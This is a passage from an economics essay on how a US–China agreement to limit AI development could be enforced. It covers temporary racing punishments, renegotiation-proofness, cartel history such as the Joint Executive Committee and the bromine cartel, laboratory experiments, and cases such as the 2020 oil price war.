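Under the constraint, the lowest δ for a one-period punishment is the gain from cheating divided by the difference between the collusive profit and the floor. The higher the floor, the more patient the firms must be. Punishing for longer lowers the required δ, but usually not to what it would be without the constraint, because later losses count for less. The AI example has the same pattern if racing is the worst the powers can do. A second period of racing lowers the required δ from 0.50 to 0.37, and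 endless racing lowers it to 0.33, which is still above the 0.25 required with one harsh period.

Some evidence suggests that firms do lengthen their punishments in this way. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite a study by Gagné and colleagues of petrol stations in Quebec, where the provincial government set a minimum price after a severe price war. Gagné and colleagues found that later price wars were milder but lasted longer, and that the minimum price had almost no net effect on average profit margins. This result fits the theory, but it comes from one regional market, and stations may have had other reasons to keep prices low for longer.

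Even without a regulator, there is also a limit to how severe a punishment can be, because a player can always walk away. A firm can stop producing, so a price war cannot push the value of its future below zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter uses this limit to show that, if firms can make a single period as harsh as they like, the best price war lasting several periods sustains no more collusion than the best one-period war. In the AI example, a power can guarantee itself −1 per period by always backing out. At δ = 1/4, one harsh period already pushes it down to that level, so a longer punishment could not sustain the agreement if the powers were less patient.

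The grim trigger, an endless return to the one-shot equilibrium, should not require less patience than Abreu's optimal penal codes, since a penal code can use that same punishment. Colombo and Labrecciosa (2005), in *The suboptimality of optimal punishments in Cournot supergames*, found that it did require less when firms' costs per unit fall steeply as they produce more. Azacis and Collie (2009), in *The optimality of optimal punishments in Cournot supergames*, traced this finding to an error in which a firm that refused the punishment produced a negative quantity. The finding therefore gives no reason to prefer an endless race.

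Slow detection is a more serious difficulty. Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita (2013), in *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags*, found that even optimal punishments fail to restore cooperation as firms take longer to discover cheating. The problem arises even in markets with few firms, according to *A note on collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags*. If a cheater in the AI example gains 1 in each of two periods before its rival finds out, one harsh period deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.64. The threshold falls to 0.58 for an endless race and 0.50 for two harsh periods. A short punishment therefore has to be longer when cheating can stay hidden for longer.

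### What could be worse than racing?

The harsh action in the example is only a number. A real action would have to hurt a rival that simply kept racing. Each side would have to be able to see whether the other was carrying it out, and both would have to be able to stop on a set date. Destroying a rival's data centres would be harsh enough, but nobody could reverse it then. Two milder candidates are to stop trading chips and to suspend cooperation on safety during the race. No AI agreement of this kind exists, so estimates of how much harm either would do are guesswork.

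**Cutting the chip trade.** During a burst, the United States could stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and China could stop selling the minerals and components that chipmakers need. American firms would lose sales that help pay for their research, and Chinese firms would lose export income. Suppliers in countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands might have to stop selling and lose income too, although they had broken no agreement.

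A trade cut has an unusual advantage as a punishment, because it makes a race worse for both sides without making it faster. Over time, a shortage of chips would slow both sides down. A cut is also fairly easy to observe, since large shipments leave records and buyers notice when deliveries stop. It doesn't have to be as severe as the −2 in the example. With the original alarm, a cut that reduced each power's payoff by just over 1, on top of the losses from the race, would shorten the burst from a year to six months. That loss is still large, about half of what the powers gain from a full period of restraint.

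The main weakness is that a power planning to cheat could stockpile chips first, and a six-month interruption would do little to the data centres it already had. Repeated use would also weaken the threat, because each interruption gives buyers a reason to develop their own supplies, and not all of them would return when trade resumed. The two sides would not suffer equally either. If one of them depended less on the trade, the interruption might do it very little harm, and the threat would restrain only the other.

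Cutting trade also works as a punishment only if there is trade to cut. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and it cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell. An agreement that reopened some of this trade would make restraint more rewarding and give the United States something to withhold if China broke the agreement.

**Suspending safety cooperation.** Two powers that had agreed on restraint might also share safety research, test each other's systems and warn each other of dangerous failures. They could stop all of this during a short burst of punishment. Stopping would cost little money and both could resume on the agreed day, but each would lose what it might have learned from the other in the meantime. Resuming would also not undo the harm from a failure that a warning would have prevented.

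The punisher would bear much of that risk itself, because a serious accident in one country's AI system could harm the other. A government that learned of a dangerous flaw in its rival's systems would want to warn it, even in the middle of a burst. A threat to withhold such warnings is therefore less credible than a threat to withhold routine research, which would hurt the rival much less. In the terms of the example, the powers would carry out the mild part of the stick but be tempted to refuse the harsh part.

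Suspending safety cooperation would be especially damaging if the suspension covered inspections. Inspectors would have to stay throughout the burst, because without them neither power could tell whether the other had stopped racing on the agreed date.

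## Why would both sides not agree to skip the punishment?

A year of racing, a cut in the chip trade and a pause in safety cooperation all hurt the victim as well as the cheat, so both governments would gain by agreeing to ignore an alarm. But if each expects forgiveness after every alarm, the threat of punishment won't deter either from cheating.

Neither power would want to back out of a burst alone, but the two could still agree to back out together. Farrell and Maskin therefore find it inconsistent to claim that cooperation can last because everyone believes the mutual punishment would be carried out. Players who think they can sustain cooperation will not give it up just because one of them once cheated, even if they had agreed beforehand to do so.

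### A test for punishments

Farrell and Maskin turned this objection into a test in 1989. An equilibrium of a repeated game is a complete plan for what each player will do after every possible course of events. A continuation is the part of the plan that remains after a particular course of events. An equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for every player than another. If one were, players who had reached the worse continuation would all want to switch to the better one. Bernheim and Ray independently developed the same idea and published it the same year.

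The one-year burst fails the test because both powers prefer to skip it. Continuing without a burst is worth 17.1 to each power, compared with 13.8 if they start with one.

Any other punishment that falls equally on both powers also fails. If the two always act alike, their payoffs are always equal, so when one continuation of the agreement is worth more than another, both prefer it and would agree to switch to it. The agreement therefore survives renegotiation only if all its continuations are worth the same. But then an alarm leaves neither power worse off, so each does best by racing. Barton (2026) states more generally in *(Ab)using Indifference* that when public signals do not reveal who cheated, the only symmetric renegotiation-proof equilibria repeat the one-shot equilibrium in every period.

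The test is a compromise about how much the past should matter. Farrell and Maskin point out that no threat would work if players always ignored the past. They therefore allow past conduct to decide between continuations that the players rank differently, but not to lead the players to a continuation that they all like less than another.

### How much each side must lose

Two powers might hope to avoid the problem by making the burst so short that neither would bother to cancel it. The earlier condition for deterrence rules this out. If g is the gain from cheating for one period, and L is the amount by which an alarm lowers the value of the agreement to each power, counted from the start of the punishment, then deterrence requires

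L ≥ g/(δ(q − p)) = 1/(0.9 × 0.4) = 2.78.

(This is the earlier minimum of 2.5, which counted from the period in which the alarm sounds.)

The calculation applies to any punishment in which both powers suffer the same loss, whether it is a race, a trade cut or a lottery between racing and forgiveness. If the punishment is severe enough to deter cheating, each power can gain at least 2.78 by cancelling it, which is as much as it gains from about eight months of restraint. Each power loses 3.2 in the one-year burst and 10.5 in an endless race. A six-month burst would reduce the loss to 1.8, but it would not deter cheating. Shortening the burst therefore reduces the temptation to forgive, but cannot remove it while the burst is still long enough to deter cheating.

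The minimum depends on the quality of the alarm and on how much a power can gain by cheating.

| Agreement | Smallest loss that deters | False alarms, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.78 | One in 5 years |
| Looser limit, which halves the gain from cheating | 1.39 | One in 5 years |
| Alarm that responds only to strong evidence | 5.85 | One in 50 years |
| Perfect alarm | 1.11 | None |

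A looser limit also helps here, because it reduces the gain from cheating, so a smaller punishment is enough to deter it. Requiring strong evidence makes false alarms rare and the agreement more valuable, but when an alarm does occur, the powers have about twice as much to gain by ignoring it. They may also have no experience of carrying out a burst.

Even if the alarm were perfect, both powers would still have something to gain from skipping the punishment. But a perfect alarm would go off only after real cheating, so two powers that complied would never have to decide whether to forgive.

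### A standard that some bursts can meet

Oddly, an agreement with one-year bursts of racing, worth 17.1, fails the test of weak renegotiation-proofness, while an arrangement to race in every period from the start, worth nothing, passes. Permanent racing has only one continuation, so the plan has no better part for the powers to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stricter test, strong renegotiation-proofness, also compares an equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

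*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) proposed a different standard. A player can credibly object to what an agreement requires next only if some other self-enforcing agreement would never, whatever happened, leave any player as badly off as the objector would be. A power that wants to skip today's burst of racing still needs a threat to deter cheating tomorrow. If every workable threat is as harsh as the present one, some power could later have the same objection, so today's objection is not credible.

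In the AI example, this standard favors short bursts of racing over long ones. Under an endless race, an alarm reduces the value of the agreement to zero, and either power could point to many agreements that never leave anyone so badly off. Even the fixed one-year burst is slightly too harsh. Suppose the powers instead raced for six months after an alarm and then held a lottery, with a 65% chance of racing for another six. Each would lose exactly 2.78 from an alarm, and neither would ever be left with less than 14.7, compared with 13.8 under the fixed burst.

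Neither power could object to this milder version. As long as both act alike, an agreement that relies on restraint is worth at most 17.5, and an alarm must reduce its value by at least 2.78, so the highest possible minimum is 14.7. Permanent racing passed Farrell and Maskin's weaker test but fails this one.

One reason to be cautious about this defence of bursts is that the standard assumes equal bargaining power. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989) explain in the working-paper version that they chose symmetric games because economists had no satisfying theory of where bargaining power comes from. The United States and China differ in chips, energy and talent, and the side that expects to do worse in a race would press harder to call it off.

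The other is that under the standard, the powers cannot treat one cancelled burst as an exception, but a government might. It might sincerely believe that this alarm was exceptional, or expect to be out of office before the next one.

### When renegotiation is expensive

*Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (McCutcheon, 1997) argues that laws against price-fixing could help the cartels they are meant to prevent. If firms can meet freely, they can talk their way out of every price war, and a firm that expects this has no reason to keep to the agreement. A moderate expected fine for meeting may not stop firms from meeting once to set up a profitable cartel, but it may stop them from meeting again just to cancel a price war.

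In the AI example, suppose each power bears a fixed loss whenever they negotiate, whether to make the agreement or to change it. With one-year bursts, the powers will accept a loss of up to 3.2 each to cancel a burst and up to 17.1 each to make the agreement. If the loss is between those two figures, they will sign the agreement but will not later negotiate away its punishments. The gain from cancelling also shrinks as the burst goes on, falling to 1.7 each by the halfway point, so a loss large enough to prevent cancellation on the first day is large enough on every later day.

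The weak point in McCutcheon's argument is that governments' diplomats, trade officials and military officers are already in regular contact, so adding one more subject to a scheduled call takes almost no effort. For the argument to work, changing the agreement itself would have to be difficult. The two powers could require both legislatures to consent before anyone cancelled a burst, or have the burst begin automatically. A leader who forgave an alarm might also be accused at home of letting a rival cheat. That political damage could be large, but it would vary with the leader and the public mood, and neither side could be sure in advance that it would be enough to deter forgiveness.

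A burdensome procedure for cancelling the punishment would also hinder the powers when they had good reason to cancel it, for example if engineers had traced the alarm to a broken sensor.

### Punishing one side only

The two powers would not agree to cancel a punishment that benefits one of them. Farrell and Maskin analyse a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example. In their punishment, as in the one-sided punishment described earlier, the cheat keeps to the limit while its victim races alone, but only for a time.

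Suppose each power can see exactly what the other does, and this punishment lasts one period. The cheat gets −1 for that period and the victim gets 3, after which both return to restraint. At δ = 0.9, the agreement is then worth 17 to the cheat and 21 to the victim, compared with 20 each if they skip the punishment, so the cheat would want to skip it but the victim would refuse.

The side that cheated also has a reason to accept its punishment. If it races instead, it gets 0 now but has to start the punishment again in the next period. Accepting is better whenever δ is at least 1/3. That much patience also deters the original cheating, so a single period of one-sided punishment works for the same range of δ as an endless race.

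In a similar example from Farrell and Maskin, two firms in a cartel earn 1/2 each by colluding. If one cheats, it then stops producing for a while, and the other serves the whole market at the monopoly price and earns 1. If the cheater produced anyway, it could earn at most 1/4 in a period.

Such punishments are not always available, but they are common enough that almost every two-player game with a finite number of actions has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves this result. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) corrects a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions by making the conditions slightly more demanding. The AI example does not depend on that proof, because the payoffs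 above can be checked directly.

**The signal must identify the cheater.** *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extended the idea to noisy signals. If the signal distinguishes one player's cheating from another's, the players can transfer future benefits from the suspect to the others instead of destroying those benefits. Very patient players then lose almost nothing to false alarms.

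Suppose every alarm in the AI example implicates one of the two powers. If both comply, each has a 5% chance of being implicated in a period. If one cheats, its own chance rises to 45% and its rival's stays at 5%. The implicated power then restrains for six months while the other races, and both can see whether it restrains. This deters cheating, because a power that cheats gains 1 but expects to lose 1.05. The agreement is worth 19.2 to each power, compared with at most 17.5 under equal punishments.

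If the alarm does not identify a culprit, the powers can still pick one at random. Barton mentions this option and another in which the players take turns benefiting at the others' expense, and finds that both are quite wasteful. In the AI example, the power that lost the draw would have to hold back for two and a half years while its rival raced alone. The agreement would be worth 17.3, slightly more than with one-year bursts, and the winner of the draw would never agree to cancel the punishment. But it is hard to imagine a government accepting this punishment for something it did not do.

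**A guilty power might come forward.** In another of Barton's examples, each player decides how much to contribute to a common project and then sees the total. Suppose there are two players, and each unit contributed takes 1 from its giver and gives both players 0.75. If both cut their contributions after a shortfall, they need a δ above about 2/3 to sustain nearly full cooperation. If the guilty player instead contributes in full while the other cuts back, which Barton calls atonement, a δ of 1/3 is enough.

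Atonement works in this example because each player can work out from the exact total what the other gave. It is impossible when players respond only to a shared public signal, since the guilty player then behaves just as an innocent one would. In practice, false alarms are also a problem, because each power knows that it has nothing to atone for and may wait for the other to confess.

One-sided punishment has other difficulties that a mutual race avoids. The powers have to verify that the punished side is holding back, which their monitoring does badly. That side gains 1 by racing in secret, as much as it would have gained by cheating on the original agreement. Each power also benefits when the other is blamed for an alarm, so it has a motive to exaggerate or fabricate evidence. Neither has that motive when an alarm leads to a burst of racing that hurts both. Racing alone could also give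 the victim a lead that lasts long after the punishment ends.

### What people do when they can talk

Experiments can test whether people cancel punishments that hurt everyone. Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Imperfect Public Monitoring*, examined the conflict between efficiency and renegotiation-proofness in games with a noisy public signal. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, studied games without this noise and varied the players' opportunities to talk.

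Cooper and Kühn had 346 undergraduates play a two-period game in which they chose a low, medium or high price in each period. In the first period, two players who both chose the high price earned 60 points each, but a player who chose the medium price when the other chose the high one earned 114. In the second period, each player earned 120 if both chose the high price and 30 if both chose the low one. In either case, neither player could have earned more by choosing a different price while the other player's price stayed the same.

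Colluding in the first period was more profitable than cheating only if cheating would lead to low prices in the second. A player who colluded throughout earned 180. A player who cheated earned 144 if its partner punished it with the low price, and 234 if both returned to the high price. Like a burst, the punishment hurt both players equally, so both would gain by skipping it.

Each subject played 20 rounds, with a new partner in each. Nobody could communicate in the first ten, and by the tenth only 4% chose the high price in the first period. In the last ten rounds, one group of 64 could chat before the first period. Another group of 76 could chat both then and between the two periods, when they knew whether anyone had cheated. According to the theory of renegotiation, this second conversation should have made collusion impossible.

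The second chat did weaken punishment. After one player cheated, at least one of the two proposed returning to the high price in 89% of the conversations, and 64% of the pairs who discussed returning did so. In the last five rounds, 75% of victims who had a second chat chose the high price after being cheated, compared with 39% of those who did not. Cheating became profitable, and in rounds 15 and 16 it raised a player's total by an average of 35 points.

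Yet the group with the second chat colluded more. Its collusion stayed high and steady, while collusion in the other group fell for several rounds before recovering to 72% in the last round. Cooper and Kühn think this is because victims used the second chat to tell the cheats off. About 73% did so, often rudely, and one wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Most players seem to have kept their word partly to avoid such messages.

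The reproaches did not work on everyone. Of the 76 players, 56 never received one, and they broke only 2% of their agreements to charge the high price. The other 20 broke 49% of theirs, including 52% of those they made after their first reproach. Collusion survived because too few players behaved this way to ruin it.

The form of the conversation mattered too. When subjects could only choose from a fixed set of messages, they could still threaten to punish cheating, but 90% of their explicit threats named the medium price, which was too mild to make cheating unprofitable, and collusion collapsed. Cooper and Kühn then added a second round of fixed messages between the periods, which made little difference. They cite a similar experiment by Andersson and Wengström in which renegotiation reduced cooperation. Victims had no way to scold cheaters in that experiment or in the fixed-message version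 of Cooper and Kühn's.

### Two governments in constant contact

These results are mixed news for an AI agreement. They support Farrell and Maskin's prediction that people who can talk will often forgive, even when forgiveness makes cheating profitable. They also show that cooperation can survive such forgiveness if people dislike being called cheats.

Governments may care less about such reproaches than students do. Cooper and Kühn doubt that their result would carry over to companies, where people decide in groups and may feel more loyal to their colleagues than to someone in another firm. The same is probably true of officials dealing with a rival state. Reproaches also depend on knowing who cheated. The students knew, but after an alarm that may be false, an accused government can deny cheating and may be telling the truth. Constant contact could therefore weaken the punishment without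 replacing it with much.

The powers could limit the grounds for forgiveness instead of limiting talks between them. The agreement might let them cancel a burst only if a joint inspection body found, before the starting date, that the alarm had an innocent cause. If inspectors could clear half of all false alarms without clearing any real cheats, the smallest punishment that deters cheating would fall from 2.78 to 2.47, and the most the agreement could be worth would rise from 17.5 to 18.9. Both powers would still gain by cancelling the remaining bursts, so they would also need a reason to respect the inspectors' decision not to clear an alarm.

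## Have temporary punishments restored cooperation in practice?

The most detailed evidence on temporary punishments comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the US East Coast between 1880 and 1886. Cartels were still legal, so the committee announced its rates openly and newspapers reported its price wars.

The cartel began with three railways, the New York Central, the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore and Ohio. They hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run it. Fink could pay clerks to count the wagons leaving Chicago, so every railway knew how much its rivals carried, but none could see whether a rival was giving customers secret discounts.

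Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data to test whether the railways had switched between collusion and price wars. A fall in the price of carrying grain does not prove such a switch, since demand or costs may have fallen too. Porter therefore estimated two equations together, which Ellison, in *Dynamic Competition*, a set of lecture slides, writes as:

log Q = a₀ − a₁ log P + a₂L

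log P = b₀ + b₁ log Q + b₂I

Q is the amount of grain shipped in a week and P is the official rate. L is 1 when ships could cross the Great Lakes and 0 when ice blocked them. I is 1 when the railways were cooperating and 0 during a price war. Open lakes took business from the railways without changing how they set prices, and a price war changed their prices without changing how much grain customers would send at a given rate. This let Porter estimate both equations and find b₂, the effect of cooperation on the price.

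Porter estimated that cooperation raised the rate by about 46% when using newspaper reports to identify the price wars, and by about 72% when inferring them from prices and shipments. The average rate was about 28 cents per 100 pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in the others. Porter rejected the hypothesis that there had been no switch between cooperation and price war.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee*, repeated the second calculation and got a difference of about 87%. But some falls in the rate were too sudden for costs to explain. At the start of the first price war, the rate dropped from 35 cents to 16 in a week. It later fell to around 12 cents, and Ellison thinks the railways were losing money at that rate. The railways spent about 28% of the 328 weeks in price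 wars, compared with a sixth of the time for two AI powers that use one-year bursts in the running example.

### What set off the railway price wars?

A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also produce two price levels, so the two levels alone do not show that the lower one was a punishment. Green and Porter's theory also predicts that a price war lasts for an unbroken stretch and begins after something that looks like cheating. Ellison (1994) tested both predictions in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*.

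The first held up well. Railways that were cooperating in one week had about a 97% chance of cooperating in the next, compared with only about 7% for railways in a price war. In this model, a price war is equally likely to end in any week, however long it has lasted, so we cannot use it to determine whether Fink fixed the length in advance.

The evidence that signs of cheating triggered price wars was weaker. A price war was somewhat more likely to start after one railway had won an unusually large share of the traffic, but the effect was barely statistically significant. The estimated effect was also too small to deter cheating, which would still have been profitable. In a lecture on the paper, Ellison explained that a railway might gain 10% of the market by cheating while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points.

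Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, and Ellison found signs that the railways gave secret discounts. Or Fink may have used a better signal of cheating that the surviving data do not capture. With only 8 to 11 price wars to study, it is hard to tell which. The rival theory of Rotemberg and Saloner, in which cartels cut prices when demand is high, fit the evidence less well. Ellison found little sign that the railways' profit margins shrank in booms or that price wars were more common then.

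Mariuzzo and Walsh looked outside the cartel, in the New York grain market, for what triggered its punishments. They compared grain futures prices, which showed what traders expected, with the prices that followed. If grain turned out more expensive than expected, the railways had carried too little of it and charged too little. Each railway could see the boom but not the prices its rivals really charged, so a railway that had missed out on the boom might suspect the others of cheating.

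A typical surprise of this kind raised the chance of a breakdown by about 3 percentage points in the short run and 15 in the long run. Changes that the railways could foresee, such as the freezing of the lakes, affected their profit margins but did not set off price wars. The surprises look like false alarms, since they came from outside the cartel. But the idea that the railways suspected each other is an interpretation, because prices and shipments do not show what anyone believed. The case also differs from Green and Porter's model, in which the trigger is an unexpected slump rather than an unexpected boom.

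### Six price wars over bromine

Before the First World War, American and German firms ran a cartel in bromine, a chemical used in sedatives. Prices collapsed six times between 1885 and 1914. *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* (Levenstein, 1996) draws on the participants' letters and contracts, which give better evidence of what they believed.

| Price war | Main cause | Length in weeks | Total fall in price |
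|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | Bargaining | 22 | 6% |
| 1888 | Imperfect monitoring | 12 | 4% |
| 1891–92 | Bargaining | 82 | 39% |
| 1902 | Imperfect monitoring | 6 | 43% |
| 1903 | Bargaining | 21 | None |
| 1905–08 | Bargaining | 201 | 57% |

Only two of the six price wars, which accounted for 18 of the 344 weeks, arose because firms could not tell whether others were cheating. In 1888, the Germans believed that American producers had broken a promise to stay out of Europe. The Germans may have been mistaken, or American customers may have resold bromine there without the producers' knowledge. In 1902, the Dow Chemical Company began selling through new distributors, and the two established distributors, Mallinckrodt and Powers & Weightman, took this as a sign that Dow meant to undercut them, though it apparently did not.

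Levenstein calls these price wars mild. The price stayed above the estimated Cournot level even in 1902, but it fell 43% that year, which is more than "mild" suggests. How the wars ended matters more for an AI agreement. They ended when the firms exchanged letters assuring each other that they would not undercut the agreed price, whereas in Green and Porter's model the firms would wait for a set period to run out. After 1902 the firms also began to use the price published in a trade journal as a common reference, to avoid another misunderstanding.

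In the bargaining wars, firms cut prices openly to get better terms, so everyone knew who had broken the agreement. The worst of these wars began in 1905, after Dow had entered the European market. The Germans retaliated by offering bromides in New York at half the going price. Dow stockpiled its American output and sold more in Europe. The war lasted nearly four years and ended with a new division of the world market that gave Dow better terms.

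This war was so destructive partly because the Germans believed that a firm's market share under a truce should match the share it had shown it could win in the fight. Dow learned of this rule only when the war was well under way. The rule gave each side a reason to fight harder as peace approached. Two AI powers would face the same temptation if their positions at the end of a burst decided the terms on which restraint resumed. They could reduce it by writing those terms into the original agreement.

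The threat of a price war did more to sustain cooperation in the bromine cartel than actual price wars did. In 1897, the firm that later became part of Dow agreed to sell no more than 200,000 pounds a year, although it could produce over 350,000. It disliked the limit but believed that its rivals had stockpiled 800,000 pounds and would dump them on the market if it refused. When it had asked for proof, the cartel's agent had shown one of its representatives the production records. No price war broke out between the end of the 1891–92 war and 1902.

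The threat of punishment also seems to have restrained Dow. When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, the German firms could no longer punish anyone, and Dow began offering bromides to British buyers within days.

By then the cartel had a cheaper way to deal with cheating. Its 1908 agreement with the Germans allowed price wars as punishment, but the firms never used them. When bromides turned up on the wrong continent, the firms analysed them to identify the producer, and the guilty side paid the other. Wolitzky's lectures recommend this kind of fine when a signal identifies the cheater.

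### Most successful cartels watch more than they punish

The same happened in many other cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that a price war is rarely a sign that a cartel is succeeding. Successful cartels prefer to prevent cheating by investing in monitoring. Some sell all their output through a joint agency, so individual firms can't offer secret discounts. In others, firms report their sales to a trade association or an outside company.

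American sugar refiners had an institute that worked rather like a court, where a firm accused of cheating could try to prove its innocence. When a firm cheated, the others either ignored it or matched its terms, but did not return to full competition. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy from a firm that had sold less than its own, and it did so the following year. Both methods kept a dispute about one firm from becoming a price war among all of them.

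Cheating was also a less common cause of cartel failure than the theory might suggest. In 19 closely studied industries, it ended fewer than 10% of cartel episodes, while new competitors ended more than a third and bargaining problems about a quarter. In broader surveys, cheating and disagreement ended between 24% and 59%, but those figures combine secret breaches with open quarrels over shares. For AI, the equivalent of a new competitor would be a third country or a company outside the agreement, and a temporary race between the two original powers would do nothing to stop it.

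Counting price wars may understate the value of punishment, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. The bromine firms' letters are unusual in showing how much such a threat mattered. The cartels that economists can study are also not a random sample, since prosecutors found many of them and successful cartels are more likely to leave records. The most cautious conclusion is that cartels need a credible threat of punishment, but those that often carry it out are doing badly.

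This weakens the case for a temporary race only somewhat, because the theory also favours better detection of violations over more frequent races. But a cartel can usually let an outside accountant inspect its books, while a state may refuse to let its main rival inspect its most secret laboratories.

### How people respond to noisy signals

Laboratory games remove some of these uncertainties, because the experimenter chooses the payoffs and the amount of noise. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they saw only a public signal of what had happened. The players earned less as the signal became noisier. Their earnings were below the maximum predicted by theory when there was little noise but above it when there was a lot, so some of them must have cooperated when a purely selfish player would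 not have.

Aoyagi and Fréchette then looked for the rule that best described how players moved between cooperation and punishment. The best fit was a simple rule in which players compared the latest signal with a single cutoff. This rule's resemblance to Green and Porter's trigger price suggests that people can arrive at something like it on their own.

Players were more patient in the experiments reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), where chance sometimes changed a player's move, so that someone who meant to cooperate might defect by accident. People cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those cases cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning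 that they tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. A later team successfully replicated the experiment, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

A burst is forgiving because it ends on a fixed date, but it is not lenient if a single alarm starts it. In the AI example, leniency would encourage cheating. Suppose the powers raced only after alarms in two consecutive periods. A power that cheated once after a period without an alarm would risk only a first alarm, which would lead to a race only if a false alarm followed in the next period. Even if that race never ended, the power would expect to lose only about 0.55 from cheating, against a gain of 1, so it would cheat whenever the previous period had been quiet.

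Leniency probably works in the laboratory because players meet many different partners, many of whom are willing to cooperate even when they would gain by cheating. Forgiving these partners after an accident keeps the cooperation going. An agreement between two governments that relied on the same goodwill would fail when one of them lacked it and stood to gain by cheating, which is the case a deterrent is meant for.

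*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) also found leniency. The experiment kept the payoffs the same and varied only what players could see. Some saw each other's moves exactly, some saw the same noisy signal, and some each saw a private noisy signal. Players sustained cooperation in all three conditions, but when information was imperfect they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which reduced the damage from noise. The result for private signals is encouraging because theory offers little assurance that cooperation will survive them.

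Reacting faster does not necessarily help. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players in a two-firm market had to wait before changing their output. When the players saw only a noisy price, being able to react quickly no longer gave them an advantage, perhaps because they punished each other on too little evidence. The parties to an AI agreement might therefore do better to wait for more evidence before starting a temporary race, provided that the cheat could not build a decisive lead in the meantime.

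### From firms to states

Unlike students and firms, governments have voters and armies, and they face no competition authority. George Downs and David Rocke's 1990 book *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* examines how rival governments might enforce limits on weapons without a treaty, each using its own build-ups and restraint to influence the other. Poor intelligence makes this difficult, because a state may respond to a build-up that never took place, and its rival may then see the response as unprovoked.

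*Optimal Imperfection?* (Downs and Rocke, 1995) examines how domestic politics affects trade agreements. A leader who signs one cannot know how strongly industries at home will later demand protection. If the penalty for any breach is very severe, the leader may refuse to sign, or may abandon the whole agreement when the pressure becomes too great. A milder penalty lets the leader break the rules when pressure is high, accept some retaliation and then comply again. This is a reason to make a temporary AI race no harsher than deterrence requires. The argument is weaker where a single breach could bring a lasting lead, as it might in AI.

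Pierre Yared's 2010 paper *A Dynamic Theory of War and Peace* offers the closest theory to a temporary AI race between states. One country demands regular concessions from another and can go to war to obtain them. The other country sometimes finds concessions very hard to make, but the aggressive country cannot tell whether a missed concession reflects real hardship or bad faith. If it always accepted hardship as an excuse, the other would always claim it, so some wars are necessary to give the other country a reason to make concessions in peacetime.

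Yared found that such wars can remain temporary in the long run only if both countries are patient, war is very damaging and concessions require little sacrifice. Otherwise the countries eventually fight without end. A race between AI powers could easily be damaging enough to meet the second condition. The third is more doubtful, because a power that thinks it is about to win may see restraint as a very large sacrifice.

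No historical case is a clean test of a burst between states. Each of the three cases below includes a breakdown in cooperation and some kind of return to it, but the parties never fixed the length of the punishment beforehand.

| Case | Was there an agreement? | Was there an alarm? | Was there a return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 2020 | Yes, but it was about to expire | No, Russia refused openly | After five weeks, to much deeper cuts |
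| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | Only parallel promises | No, the Soviet Union announced its tests | After almost two years, to a partial ban |
| US–China tariffs, 2025 | A truce, from May | Partly, because each side disputed the other's conduct | Within weeks, to further truces |

### The oil price war of 2020

From 2017, Russia and several other producers limited their oil output together with OPEC, the exporters' group whose largest producer is Saudi Arabia. On 6 March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, Russia refused to join a further cut that Saudi Arabia wanted. The existing limits were due to expire at the end of the month. Within days, Saudi Arabia lowered its prices and announced it would pump more than 12 million barrels a day in April. On 9 March, the price of Brent crude fell by about a quarter, its steepest one-day fall since the Gulf War of 1991.

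On 12 April, the producers agreed to cut their combined output by 9.7 million barrels a day from May, about a tenth of previous world consumption. The price war had lasted about five weeks, and Russia accepted far larger cuts than those it had refused in March.

The price war was closer to the bromine cartel's bargaining wars than to a successful punishment. Saudi Arabia wanted Russia to accept new terms and was not responding to an uncertain sign of cheating. It also set no date for stopping. The price war was not the only cause of the result. Demand collapsed further in March and April than either government had expected, and the United States, whose own oil companies were in trouble, pressed both of them to settle.

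The damage continued after the price war ended. Oil pumped in April helped to fill the world's storage tanks, and on 20 April, eight days after the agreement, the main American oil futures price fell below zero. The producers could at least reduce this surplus by pumping less in the following months.

### Nuclear testing, 1958–63

The nuclear test moratorium resembles an AI agreement more closely, since two rivals that distrusted each other limited their development of a dangerous technology. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without signing a treaty, while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said that it would not test unless the Western powers did.

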